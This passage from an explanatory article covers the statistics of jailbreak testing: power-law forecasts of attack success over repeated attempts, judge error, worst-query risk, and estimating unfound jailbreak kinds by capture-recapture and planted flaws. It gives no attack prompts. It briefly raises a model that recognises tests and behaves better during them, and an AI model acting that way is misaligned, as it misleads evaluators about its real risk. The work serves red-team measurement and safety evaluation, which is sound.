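The same half hour is also a good test of whether that limit will last. If many of the three million inputs reach new code, the fuzzer will save some of them as seeds once the tester switches saving back on, and its odds of a crash may soon change considerably. If none do, the fuzzer would have saved nothing in that time even with saving on, so the limit should hold until the fuzzer next gets past a check.

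## How does the chance of a jailbreak grow with more attempts?

Given enough attempts, an attacker can often get harmful answers to most requests on a test list, but the last few may take thousands more attempts. The share that the model still refuses tends to fall roughly as a power of the number of attempts. Researchers can forecast this fall fairly well from a small sample, as long as the requests and the attack stay the same.

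### The same sum as in fuzzing

A typical test uses a fixed list of harmful requests, such as 159 from HarmBench, a standard collection. The tester makes $N$ independent attempts at each request, and a judge, usually another AI model, decides whether each answer is harmful. A request counts as broken from the first attempt that gets a harmful answer from the tested model.

If each attempt at request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the expected share of the $K$ requests on the list that hasn't broken after $N$ attempts is

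$$R(N)=\frac1K\sum_i(1-p_i)^N$$

The same sum describes blackbox fuzzing, with bugs in place of requests. A fuzzing input can trigger any bug, whereas each jailbreak attempt targets a single request, so trying each of 159 requests 100 times takes 15,900 attempts. The tester also wrote the list of requests and so knows exactly how many have not yet been jailbroken, while someone running a fuzzer never knows how many bugs remain.

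For a single request, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail falls exponentially with $N$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* with jailbreak data on the 159 HarmBench requests. But for most models, the average of this chance over all requests fell more slowly, as a power law, because easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. They proved that the average follows a power law for large $N$ only if the distribution of per-attempt success rates across requests also follows a power law near zero.

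The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, has this property. Under Beta($a$, $b$), the density of requests with a small success rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{a-1}$, so a smaller $a$ means more requests that almost never break. (This $a$ is not the exponent of a rank law.) When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-pN}$, and

$$\int_0^\infty p^{a-1}e^{-pN}\,dp=\frac{\Gamma(a)}{N^a}$$

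where $\Gamma(a)$, the gamma function, doesn't depend on $N$. With the Beta distribution's own constants, the share of requests still unbroken is

$$R(N)\approx\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

For example, let $a$ be 0.2 and $b$ be 1. Since $32^{0.2}=2$, every 32-fold increase in attempts halves the share.

| Attempts at each request | Requests still unbroken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 32 | 46% |
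| 1,024 | 23% |
| 32,768 | 11% |
| about a million | 6% |

Each doubling of the number of attempts breaks about 13% of the remaining requests. Under Böhme and Falk's rule for fuzzing, each doubling instead finds the same number of bugs. If requests are grouped into ranges of success rate, each half as high as the one before, then with $a=0.2$ each range contains 13% fewer requests than the previous one. If $a$ were zero, every range would contain the same number, and this even spread on a logarithmic scale produces the fuzzing rule.

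### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Requests with tiny success rates are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models. For each request, they first took each model's single most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
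|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 would have looked about equally safe in a test with one answer per request. After 10,000 answers per request, almost three times as many requests had jailbroken Llama as Phi-4.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

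Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution to predict the results of a large test from a small one. They make 100 attempts at each request and count the successes. Next they find the values of $a$ and $b$ that make those counts most likely, allowing for luck in each count. Finally they extend the unbroken share that they observed after 100 attempts:

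$$R(N)\approx R(100)\left(\frac{100}{N}\right)^a$$

If 30% of the requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.4, about 12% should be unbroken after 1,000.

They tested this on the 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. The forecast share of requests broken after 1,000 attempts was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the sum, was off by 12.04 points. It fails because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. A request with a true success rate of 0.3% has a 74% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but only a 5% chance of none in 1,000.

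The largest error was 6 points, with a forecast of 82.5% and a result of 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high, so the method tends to make models look slightly safer than they are. The forecasts also extend only one order of magnitude ahead.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had broken more requests by the 15th. The share of requests still unbroken falls faster when $a$ is larger. Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small $a$ lets an attacker reach a high success rate with surprisingly few attempts, but this contradicts their formula.

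A simpler way to forecast is to plot the early results on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often goes wrong with small samples. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve may also reflect requests that soon stop mattering. Suppose the unbroken share is really

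$$R(N)=\frac{0.9}{N}+\frac{0.1}{N^{0.1}}$$

The first term dominates at the start, and the second dominates later. A line through the results for one and ten attempts predicts that 0.08% of the requests will survive 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 4%, about 50 times higher, so here the line makes the model look much weaker than it is.

Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution to the counts, but they use more of the attempts on the requests that have proved hardest. A tester learns little from measuring whether an easy request succeeds 25% or 75% of the time, since either way it will almost certainly succeed within a few dozen attempts.

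### Does the exponent stay fixed?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the power law is only an approximation, with an exponent that rises as attempts continue. On 400 harmful requests, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. Under a Beta distribution, the exponent should also rise at first, because the power law holds only for large $N$. It should then level off at $a$, but Biroli saw no sign of this.

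A log-normal distribution of success rates fits this better. It has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution with the same middle, so the share of requests still unbroken eventually falls faster than any fixed power of the number of attempts. Biroli fitted both distributions to tests with 100 variations of each request, then compared their forecasts with the results of 10,000 variations. For two small Qwen models, the log-normal forecast of the unbroken share was off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta forecast was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

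This is a good test of the curve's shape, but not of forecasting from few answers. Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 variations when fitting the log-normal, so the "small" test used 30,000 answers per request to predict the outcome of 10,000. All the models in the study were also small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Still, a rising exponent would explain why most of Feng and colleagues' forecasts were slightly too low.

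The share of requests still unbroken cannot follow a power law forever when the list of requests is finite. Once every request but the hardest has almost certainly been broken, the expected unbroken share depends only on that request and falls exponentially. Biroli's curves turned exponential in this way, and did so later when the list was longer. Schaeffer and colleagues had found a similar exception in Llama 3 8B, where the attack broke every request within the budget and the unbroken share fell faster than a power law. A steep drop at the end of a test may therefore come from the length of the list rather than from a weakness in the model.

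### Repeated attempts multiply the judge's mistakes

If each request is tried 10,000 times, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one answer per request by mistake. It would therefore report almost two-thirds of requests as jailbroken even if every answer was safe.

Judges can be far worse than that. One judge flagged 4.4% of the answers from one of Biroli's models as harmful, while another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. A human who checked the flagged answers blind found that only 14% of the first judge's were harmful, compared with 79% of the second's. Biroli's comparison of the two distributions came out the same way with either judge, but the success rates mean little unless the reader knows which judge was used.

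The experiment with 10,000 answers per request could have the same problem, but only 17.9% of the requests broke for Olmo-3-7B. If the judge wrongly flagged Olmo's answers at the same rate on every request, that rate was at most about 2 in 100,000. A rate that low can't account for the 74% of requests that broke for Llama-3.1-8B, though the judge could have made more mistakes on Llama's answers.

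### Forecasting the riskiest query

A developer usually faces many people asking different things, not one person repeating a fixed list. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore ask how dangerous the most dangerous of, say, 90,000 queries will be. They define the worst-query risk as the highest probability, among all the queries, that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. Their method estimates it from 100 to 1,000 test queries:

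1. Draw the test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. For each query, measure the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the behavior.
3. Turn each probability into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, which is higher for riskier queries.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high against the score, and fit a straight line.
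5. Extend the line to the point where only one query in 90,000 would score higher, and turn that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. It means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in $10^8$ chance of producing the behavior and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in $10^6$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. It should shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 4.5 (about 1 in 32,000) at 10,000 queries and about 3.4 (about 1 in 2,400) at 100,000.

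Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries and came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. The forecast was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases. When they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, the forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

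The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A line through ten points depends heavily on which ten queries happened to come up.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because this was faster, although a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

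When harmful answers are rare, estimating their probability by ordinary sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correct for the difference. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely in the less safe version as in the original, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

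They then used these estimates to predict the worst-query risk among held-out queries. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. The queries were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random into 30% for fitting and 70% for checking, so nearly every held-out query was a rewording of a request that also appeared in the fitting set.

### What does "no failures seen" mean?

If a model gives 300 safe answers to a request and no harmful ones, the rule of three puts the chance of a harmful answer below 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't show how far below. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample of ordinary size can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, because the rare output will almost certainly not appear in either case. They consider the difference important because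 an attacker can make a rare input common.

When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, without trying to make them more effective, the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

Suppose one wording in 25 produces a harmful answer 19% of the time and the others practically never do. A tester who picks one wording at random and samples 100 answers will see no harmful answers 96% of the time. If the tester instead picks a wording at random for each answer, the 100 answers will include a harmful one 53% of the time.

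The way an answer begins can matter as much as the wording of the request. For each of 100 harmful requests, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, took the 100 first words (or pieces of words) that the model was most likely to start its answer with, and had the model continue from each one 100 times. Some requests looked safe because none of the 100 continuations from the most likely opening was harmful. Of these requests, 53.1% for Gemma 3, 68.1% for Gemma 4 and 34.5% for Qwen 3.8 had another opening from which at least half the continuations were harmful.

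These percentages don't measure how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer, since the model might choose some of those openings only once in a million answers. For Gemma 4, the average chance of a harmful answer to a plain request was 3.5% when each opening was weighted by how often the model chooses it, and 14.2% when all 100 openings were weighted equally.

The rule of three therefore still applies when the tester samples answers in the normal way, because unusual openings appear in the sample about as often as users will see them. But the finding undermines tests that check only the model's most likely answer, or that assume the result will still hold when someone changes how the model starts its answers. For 34% to 68% of the requests that looked safe, changing the first word of the answer could lead to a high-risk one.

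### How is success spread in recent models?

Tests in 2026 show that success is very uneven across requests, as the power law requires. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests of 55 kinds. Two of the attacks ran against all three models, giving 15,652 request-attack pairs per model. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

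| Model | Successes | Success rate | Highest rate reported for one kind of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 902 | 5.76% | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 426 | 2.72% | 21.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,282 | 8.19% | 45.6% |

The requests that were hard to jailbreak differed from model to model. One kind of cybersecurity request succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. The 45.6% for Fable 5.1 came from requests about psychological manipulation. An average over all the requests therefore depends heavily on how many of each kind are on the list, and so do the values of $a$ and $b$ a tester would fit to it.

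The ranking of the models is less certain. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may have raised Fable 5.1's rate. The rates also depend on how many judges must agree. If all five had to, the rate would drop from 5.76% to 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and from 8.19% to 4.11% for Fable 5.1.

One of the two attacks took up to three steps, and just over half of its successes came at the first step (247 of 477 for Fable 5 and 364 of 670 for Fable 5.1). If every request had the same small chance of breaking at each step, each step would have produced about a third of the successes. One would expect this pattern if a few requests break easily and the rest hardly ever do.

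But this attack also adapts each step to the model's previous replies, so its chance of success changes during the attack, like that of a greybox fuzzer. Against Fable 5, it succeeded on 393 requests, while the other attack, which makes a single attempt without feedback, succeeded on 33. Part of the gap is because the adaptive attack made more attempts. The forecasts from repeated attempts don't cover adaptive attacks, because they assume that every attempt at a given request has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks that adapt to earlier replies, and Jones and colleagues didn't test them.

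### Known requests, known attacks

All these methods measure how often a known attack succeeds on known requests, or on queries from the same source. The estimates of $a$ and $b$ apply to one combination of attack, model, judge and list of requests, and Feng and colleagues warn that the forecast may change with a different list.

Published benchmarks have the same limit. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 264 harmful prompts, first as written and then under known attacks. They took the attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and deliberately developed no new ones. The attacks raised the overall share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but lowered it for three of the models. Those three may recognise familiar attacks and refuse any prompt that uses one, which would give no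 protection against an unfamiliar attack.

A new kind of attack gives every request a new success rate. A request that has failed a million times with the old attack might succeed on the first attempt with the new one, much as a model found the FFmpeg vulnerability by reading the code after fuzzers had missed it. More attempts with the old attack would narrow the estimate of its success rate but provide no evidence about the new attack's rate.

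## Can red-teaming results tell how many jailbreaks remain?

Red-teaming results can give a rough minimum for how many kinds of jailbreak remain undiscovered, and an estimate of the chance that the same testers' next attempt will reveal a new kind. They can't give a maximum, just as fuzzing results can't give one for bugs. No published study seems to have applied the Good-Turing estimate, Chao's formula or capture-recapture (which compares what separate searchers found) to jailbreaks, so nobody has measured how accurate these figures would be.

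Red teams usually measure only what they have found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) rates its system on measures that include how many confirmed vulnerabilities it finds per unit of time, how many of six threat categories it covers, and how much its findings differ from known attacks. *ASPIRE* (2026) borrows diversity indices from ecology, such as the chance that two randomly chosen findings belong to different categories. *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings, 2025) estimates a "residual risk", but calculates it in money from the results of attacks already run, so it doesn't measure the chance of finding something new.

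Outsiders would struggle to do these calculations themselves, because the estimators need the number of attempts and how many times each kind of jailbreak turned up. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both harmful results and tests.

### Counting what a model hasn't shown yet

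The closest work on AI models estimates how much they know. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases and merged different names for the same theorem. They used the numbers of theorems that appeared once, twice and so on to estimate how many a model would name if it gave another 100 times as many answers.

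ChatGPT-4o named 702 theorems out of an estimated 1,189. When Li and colleagues also counted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items, it had named 974 out of an estimated 2,410. This change in the counting rule raised the estimated unseen share from 41% to 60%.

Some of these totals can't be right. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 are 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical items of all kinds, including theorems. For Mistral-7B, they are 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases in all. The likely reason is that the method extrapolates too far. Orlitsky and colleagues proved a limit on extrapolation that, for 600,000 answers, is a new sample about 13 times the size of the original, but Li and colleagues extrapolated to 100 times.

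McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate how many different meanings a model's answers to one question could have, because a model that gives many different answers is more likely to be wrong. They typically draw only ten answers. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, cite a result that no method can reliably estimate the total from a sample that small if there are more than about 35 meanings.

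One of the formulas that McCabe and colleagues build on estimates the total number of meanings by dividing the number seen by the Good-Turing estimate of coverage, $1-f_1/n$. This works only if all meanings are equally likely. Coverage is the share of future answers whose meaning has already appeared, and it can be close to 100% while most of the rare meanings are still missing. Jailbreaks differ enormously in rarity, so the formula would badly underestimate how many there are.

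### An invented example

Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts to jailbreak a model. Most fail. Among the successes, 22 kinds of jailbreak turn up once, 8 turn up twice, and the rest turn up more often. The Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{22}{10{,}000}=0.22\%$$

or one new kind for about every 450 further attempts. Chao's formula puts the number of unseen kinds at no less than about

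$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=\frac{22^2}{2\times 8}\approx 30$$

Dividing the number of kinds found by coverage would increase it by only 0.2%, which is less than one kind unless the team had already found more than 450.

Now suppose the team sorts the same successes into broader kinds. For example, it now counts all role-play attacks as one kind, instead of counting each fictional character as a separate kind.

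| | Fine sorting | Coarse sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen once | 22 | 10 |
| Kinds seen twice | 8 | 6 |
| Chance that the next attempt shows a new kind | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| Minimum number of unseen kinds | 30 | 8 |

Nothing about the model or the attempts has changed. Both columns are correct answers, but to different questions.

These figures also vary a lot by chance. With 6 doubletons instead of 8, the minimum in the finely sorted data would be 40, and with 11 it would be 22. The discovery probability is somewhat less uncertain, and its 95% interval is about 0.1% to 0.34% if the attempts are independent and the odds fixed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any set of odds, but it is again far looser, at about 5 percentage points either way, or 23 times the estimate.

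### What counts as one kind of jailbreak?

A good rule for sorting crashes in fuzzing is that two crashes come from the same bug if one patch stops both. Jailbreaks have no equivalent rule, because developers mostly respond to them by training the model further or adding a filter. Either fix may stop hundreds of differently worded prompts at once, or stop a trick for one subject and leave it working for another. A red team could reasonably sort the jailbreaks it finds by wording, technique, subject of the request, or some combination.

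One workable way to decide whether two variants of an attack count as one species is to check whether they succeed on the same requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. Suppose two variants each succeed on 40% of requests. If their union coverage is 42%, they are nearly the same attack and could count as one species. If it is 75%, they should count as two, because a developer who stops one has done little to stop the other.

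A fixed list of categories makes sorting more consistent but limits what the estimate can cover. *ASPIRE* sorts finds by the damage done, the method of attack and the place where the attacker hid the instructions. With five options for each, there would be at most 125 combinations, and only the empty ones could count as undiscovered. A new technique would either be put in a category where it doesn't belong or be left out. At the other extreme, attackers can combine techniques, so a list that treats every combination of techniques as a separate species may have no practical end.

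The team can make its sorting consistent by setting the rule before testing begins and having two people sort the same finds separately to see whether they agree. It can also publish estimates for both a coarse and a fine grouping. These steps would stop anyone from choosing the grouping that gives the number they prefer, but there would still be no single true number of jailbreaks.

### Two teams and their overlap

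Capture-recapture doesn't need singletons. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked. Two red teams can apply the method to jailbreaks by searching the same model separately and comparing their lists.

Suppose team A finds 30 kinds, team B finds 24, and 12 kinds are on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the kinds there are, its 24 finds imply a total of

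$$\frac{30\times 24}{12}=60$$

The teams found 42 different kinds between them, which leaves 18 unseen. (A correction for small numbers lowers the total slightly, to 58.6.)

The weak step is assuming that team B was as likely to find the kinds of jailbreak team A missed as the kinds team A found. Suppose the model has 140 kinds of jailbreak. Twenty are fairly obvious, and team A finds 90% of them while team B finds 60%. The other 120 are obscure, and each team finds 10% of them.

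| | Obvious (20) | Obscure (120) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A finds | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Team B finds | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Both find | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

The lists look the same as before, so the estimate is again 60, but 98 kinds are unseen instead of 18. The teams never spoke to each other, and their lists overlap heavily only because the same kinds were easy for both to find. The formula gives a low estimate of how many kinds remain when the overlap is heavy, regardless of the cause.

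Automated red teams probably have this problem badly. Mitra (2026) notes in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* that language models used as attackers suffer from mode collapse, meaning they keep repeating a few patterns. Programs written by language models also seem to share similar mistakes. In a benchmark that *SoK* (2026) cites, three versions of a program written by language models gave only 43% of the benefit that three independent versions would have given. Two copies of the same attacking model are therefore a poor choice for the two teams.

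The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the work, with one testing cybersecurity requests and the other biology, their lists will hardly overlap. With 3 kinds in common instead of 12, the estimate would be 240. Careless matching also raises the estimate, because a kind that the teams list under different names doesn't count as an overlap.

False finds also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works out the case where one list is complete and correct and the other contains errors. If only half the entries on the faulty list are real, the estimate is twice the true total. In the example, if 6 of team B's 24 finds were false alarms, the total should have been 45, with 9 unseen kinds instead of 18.

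Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document. When Eick and colleagues introduced the idea, they tried it on 13 reviews of requirements and designs, but they couldn't check the estimates because nobody knew the true number of defects.

### Six conditions from agents' logs

In November 2026, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on a problem with a known answer, the number of actions by AI agents that were missing from every log. Two programs replayed recorded sessions of agents at work. Two logs received reports of each action through relay programs, which Theodoro shut down mid-run for 15 to 45 seconds. A third record was the final state of the agents' working environment, which shows an action only if nothing later undid or overwrote it.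 A separate ledger, hidden from the estimator, held the true count, 316 to 353 actions per run. On average, 6.8% of them were in no log.

With all three records, the estimate's 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 90%. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true count in just 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. Both relays had gone down together, so the logs were missing the same actions and matched on the rest, much as two red teams that think alike would tend to miss the same jailbreaks and find the same ones.

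Theodoro lists six conditions for trusting the estimate. The counterparts in the right-hand column are what they would require of red teams.

| Condition for agents' logs | Counterpart for red teams |
|---|---|
| No complete count is available | Nobody has a full list of the model's jailbreaks |
| Records of the same action match exactly | Both teams sort finds into kinds by the same rule |
| At least two logs list every action individually, whatever route it takes, and no log loses a whole batch at once | Each kind is within reach of at least two teams, and no team skips a whole family |
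| One record is of a different sort | One team searches in a different way |
| That record shows the actions the logs lost as often as it shows the others | That team is as likely to find what the others missed as what they found |
| The margin of error allows for losses in blocks | The margin allows for a team missing related jailbreaks together |

The condition about what the others missed is the hardest to meet, and even a slight violation can make the interval unreliable. In a simulation, Theodoro raised the rate of loss by a fifth for actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before. The failure couldn't be detected from the output in this or any of the other cases, so Theodoro recommends checking the conditions by reviewing the design. For jailbreaks, that means checking whether the second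 team uses a different method, such as reading the model's internal activity or searching real users' conversations instead of writing prompts.

Theodoro also cites a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that applies capture-recapture to security audits in which a language model examines a web application from several angles. It treats each angle as a separate team. This is the nearest thing to using the method on red-teaming, but the different angles may well miss the same flaws. In the experiment by Neef and colleagues, comparing the models' lists of findings would not have revealed the WordPress flaw that all six missed.

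### Planting known flaws

A developer could measure more directly what share of jailbreaks a red team catches by planting some. It could secretly train a copy of the model to be vulnerable to 20 particular tricks and give that copy to the team. If the team finds 15 of the 20, it has caught 75%. If it also finds 45 kinds that nobody planted, and these were as hard to find as the planted ones, there are about 60 unplanted kinds in all, and about 15 remain undiscovered.

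An estimate based on planted flaws is reliable only if they resemble the natural ones. In a fuzzing study by Bundt and colleagues, AFL with a dictionary found 76% of the planted bugs, but no fuzzer found any of the known real ones. Using the 76% figure for real bugs would have greatly overstated the share found, though the study's setup partly explains the gap.

The share of flaws found can also depend on how many there are. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on code files with one to nine known vulnerabilities each. Qwen2.5-32B found 70% of the vulnerabilities when there was one per file and 15% when there were nine. The models tended to stop after reporting a few. A red team that finds most of a few planted jailbreaks might therefore find a much smaller share in a model that has many.

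Kaur recommends a related test, a positive control, in which the red team first tries its method on a model known to be capable of the harm. Without one, nobody can tell how strongly a failure to find anything suggests that a model is safe. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign appears to succeed against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, even five failures in a row divide those odds by only about 7.6. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but hardly ever report how often their red teams succeed against them.

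Planting flaws can't supply the true total, but it can show which kinds the team misses. If the team catches 18 of 20 flaws that depend on wording and none of 20 that take a long conversation to set up, the developer knows to search long conversations next. Kaur points out that a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would undermine this, because an attack might work on the control during the test but not on the real target.

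### Attempts that build on one another

Good-Turing and Chao's formula assume independent attempts, but skilled red teamers' attempts aren't independent. *CART* (2026) describes an automated system in which each test helps to choose the next. The system finds more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts, but its designers caution that the results are not estimates of failure rates in real use.

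Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the testers' habits. If a tester finds a weakness and keeps exploiting it, singletons become common kinds, and the estimate of what is left falls although the tester has learned nothing about the rest. A greybox fuzzer's adaptive bias can arise in the same way. A tester who gets credit only for new finds moves on after each success, so almost every kind is a singleton and the estimate is far too high. Mitra's system keeps an archive of attacks that differ in strategy, encoding and length. This is a sensible way to find more kinds, but you can't count singletons and doubletons from a list that keeps only one example of each kind.

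Even without adaptation, 10,000 prompts may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones, because testers often write them as variations on a modest number of templates. If the prompts come in families of 25 and results within each family have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's formula makes them equivalent to about 2,900 independent prompts.

Testers can fix this by counting each whole campaign as one trial. In Kaur's terms, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 such campaigns and 22 kinds of jailbreak turn up in only one campaign each. The next campaign should then show 0.22 new kinds on average, or about one new kind every four or five campaigns. This estimate holds however the prompts within a campaign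 depend on each other, but the sample is much smaller, with 100 trials instead of 10,000.

Automated tests can instead draw prompts independently from a stated source. *BEAVER* (2025) does this with 300 prompts per task to bound the share of risky prompts. The bound applies only to that source.

### A model that keeps changing

Retraining a model can change the odds of every jailbreak at once, whereas a patch to one part of a program usually doesn't change the odds of triggering unrelated bugs. In *ARES* (2026), a system that alternates red teaming with repairs found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5% in the original model and 4.3% in the repaired one. The remaining failures were of a different kind and often involved complex reasoning or requests on the border between helpful and harmful, so singletons from before the repair would have been a poor guide to them.

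The fall to 4.3% may also overstate how well the repair worked. If the second-round attacks came from the same generator as those used to train the model, the result mostly shows that the model learned to resist that generator.

This assumption is the easiest to satisfy before release. The developer can freeze one version, finish the count, fix the jailbreaks found and start a new count from zero. After release, the developer may change the model or its filters every few weeks, and each change makes the old estimate out of date.

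### A judge that makes mistakes

False alarms can badly inflate the estimate because they tend to look like singletons. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts produce about ten false alarms, and the team may record each as a new kind because they have nothing in common. Removing ten false singletons from the 22 in the invented example lowers the minimum number of unseen kinds from 30 to 9. One-off reports were also common in the AI code reviews by Tal and colleagues.

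Fixing this takes little work, because people need to check only the answers behind the singletons and doubletons, and the example has just 38 of those. The attacking model shouldn't do the checking, since *CART* found that the model that writes the best tests isn't necessarily the best judge of the answers.

Harmful answers that the judge labels safe are harder to deal with. Even if a person read 300 randomly chosen "safe" answers and found none harmful, up to 1% of all "safe" answers could still be harmful by the rule of three. That would be nearly 100 missed jailbreaks in 10,000 attempts. Any estimate therefore covers only the jailbreaks that the judge can detect.

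### Testers who aren't the attackers

A red team's estimate describes what that team would find next. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues studied more than 500 pairings of an attacking model with a target and found that more capable models make better attackers. Next year's attacking model may routinely find a kind of jailbreak that today's finds once in a million attempts. The estimate also depends on the type of attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a guard model let through 3% of one family of attacks and 19% of another.

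Test prompts also don't look much like what users write. Kaur compared two standard collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures, prompts within the collections were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries reflect ordinary use, and real attacks might be closer to the test prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

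A developer can partly fix this by sampling from its logs of real attempts to break its models, adding attackers of several kinds, and repeating the count whenever a stronger attacking model appears. But no sample can include a technique that nobody has invented yet. This is the only assumption on the list that better design can't fully fix, and it is also the most important one for a model that will face determined attackers.

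### From 10,000 tests to a billion prompts

Angell and colleagues note that people query AI models billions of times a day. Suppose the model in the example receives a billion prompts after its 10,000 tests, all of them attempts like the red team's. That is 100,000 times the sample. The rule of thumb from ecology allows a forecast for another 10,000 attempts, and the most generous theoretical limit allows one for about 92,000.

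Beyond that, the forecast depends almost entirely on how the odds of the rare kinds are distributed.

| Pattern of odds | New kinds in the next billion attempts |
|---|---|
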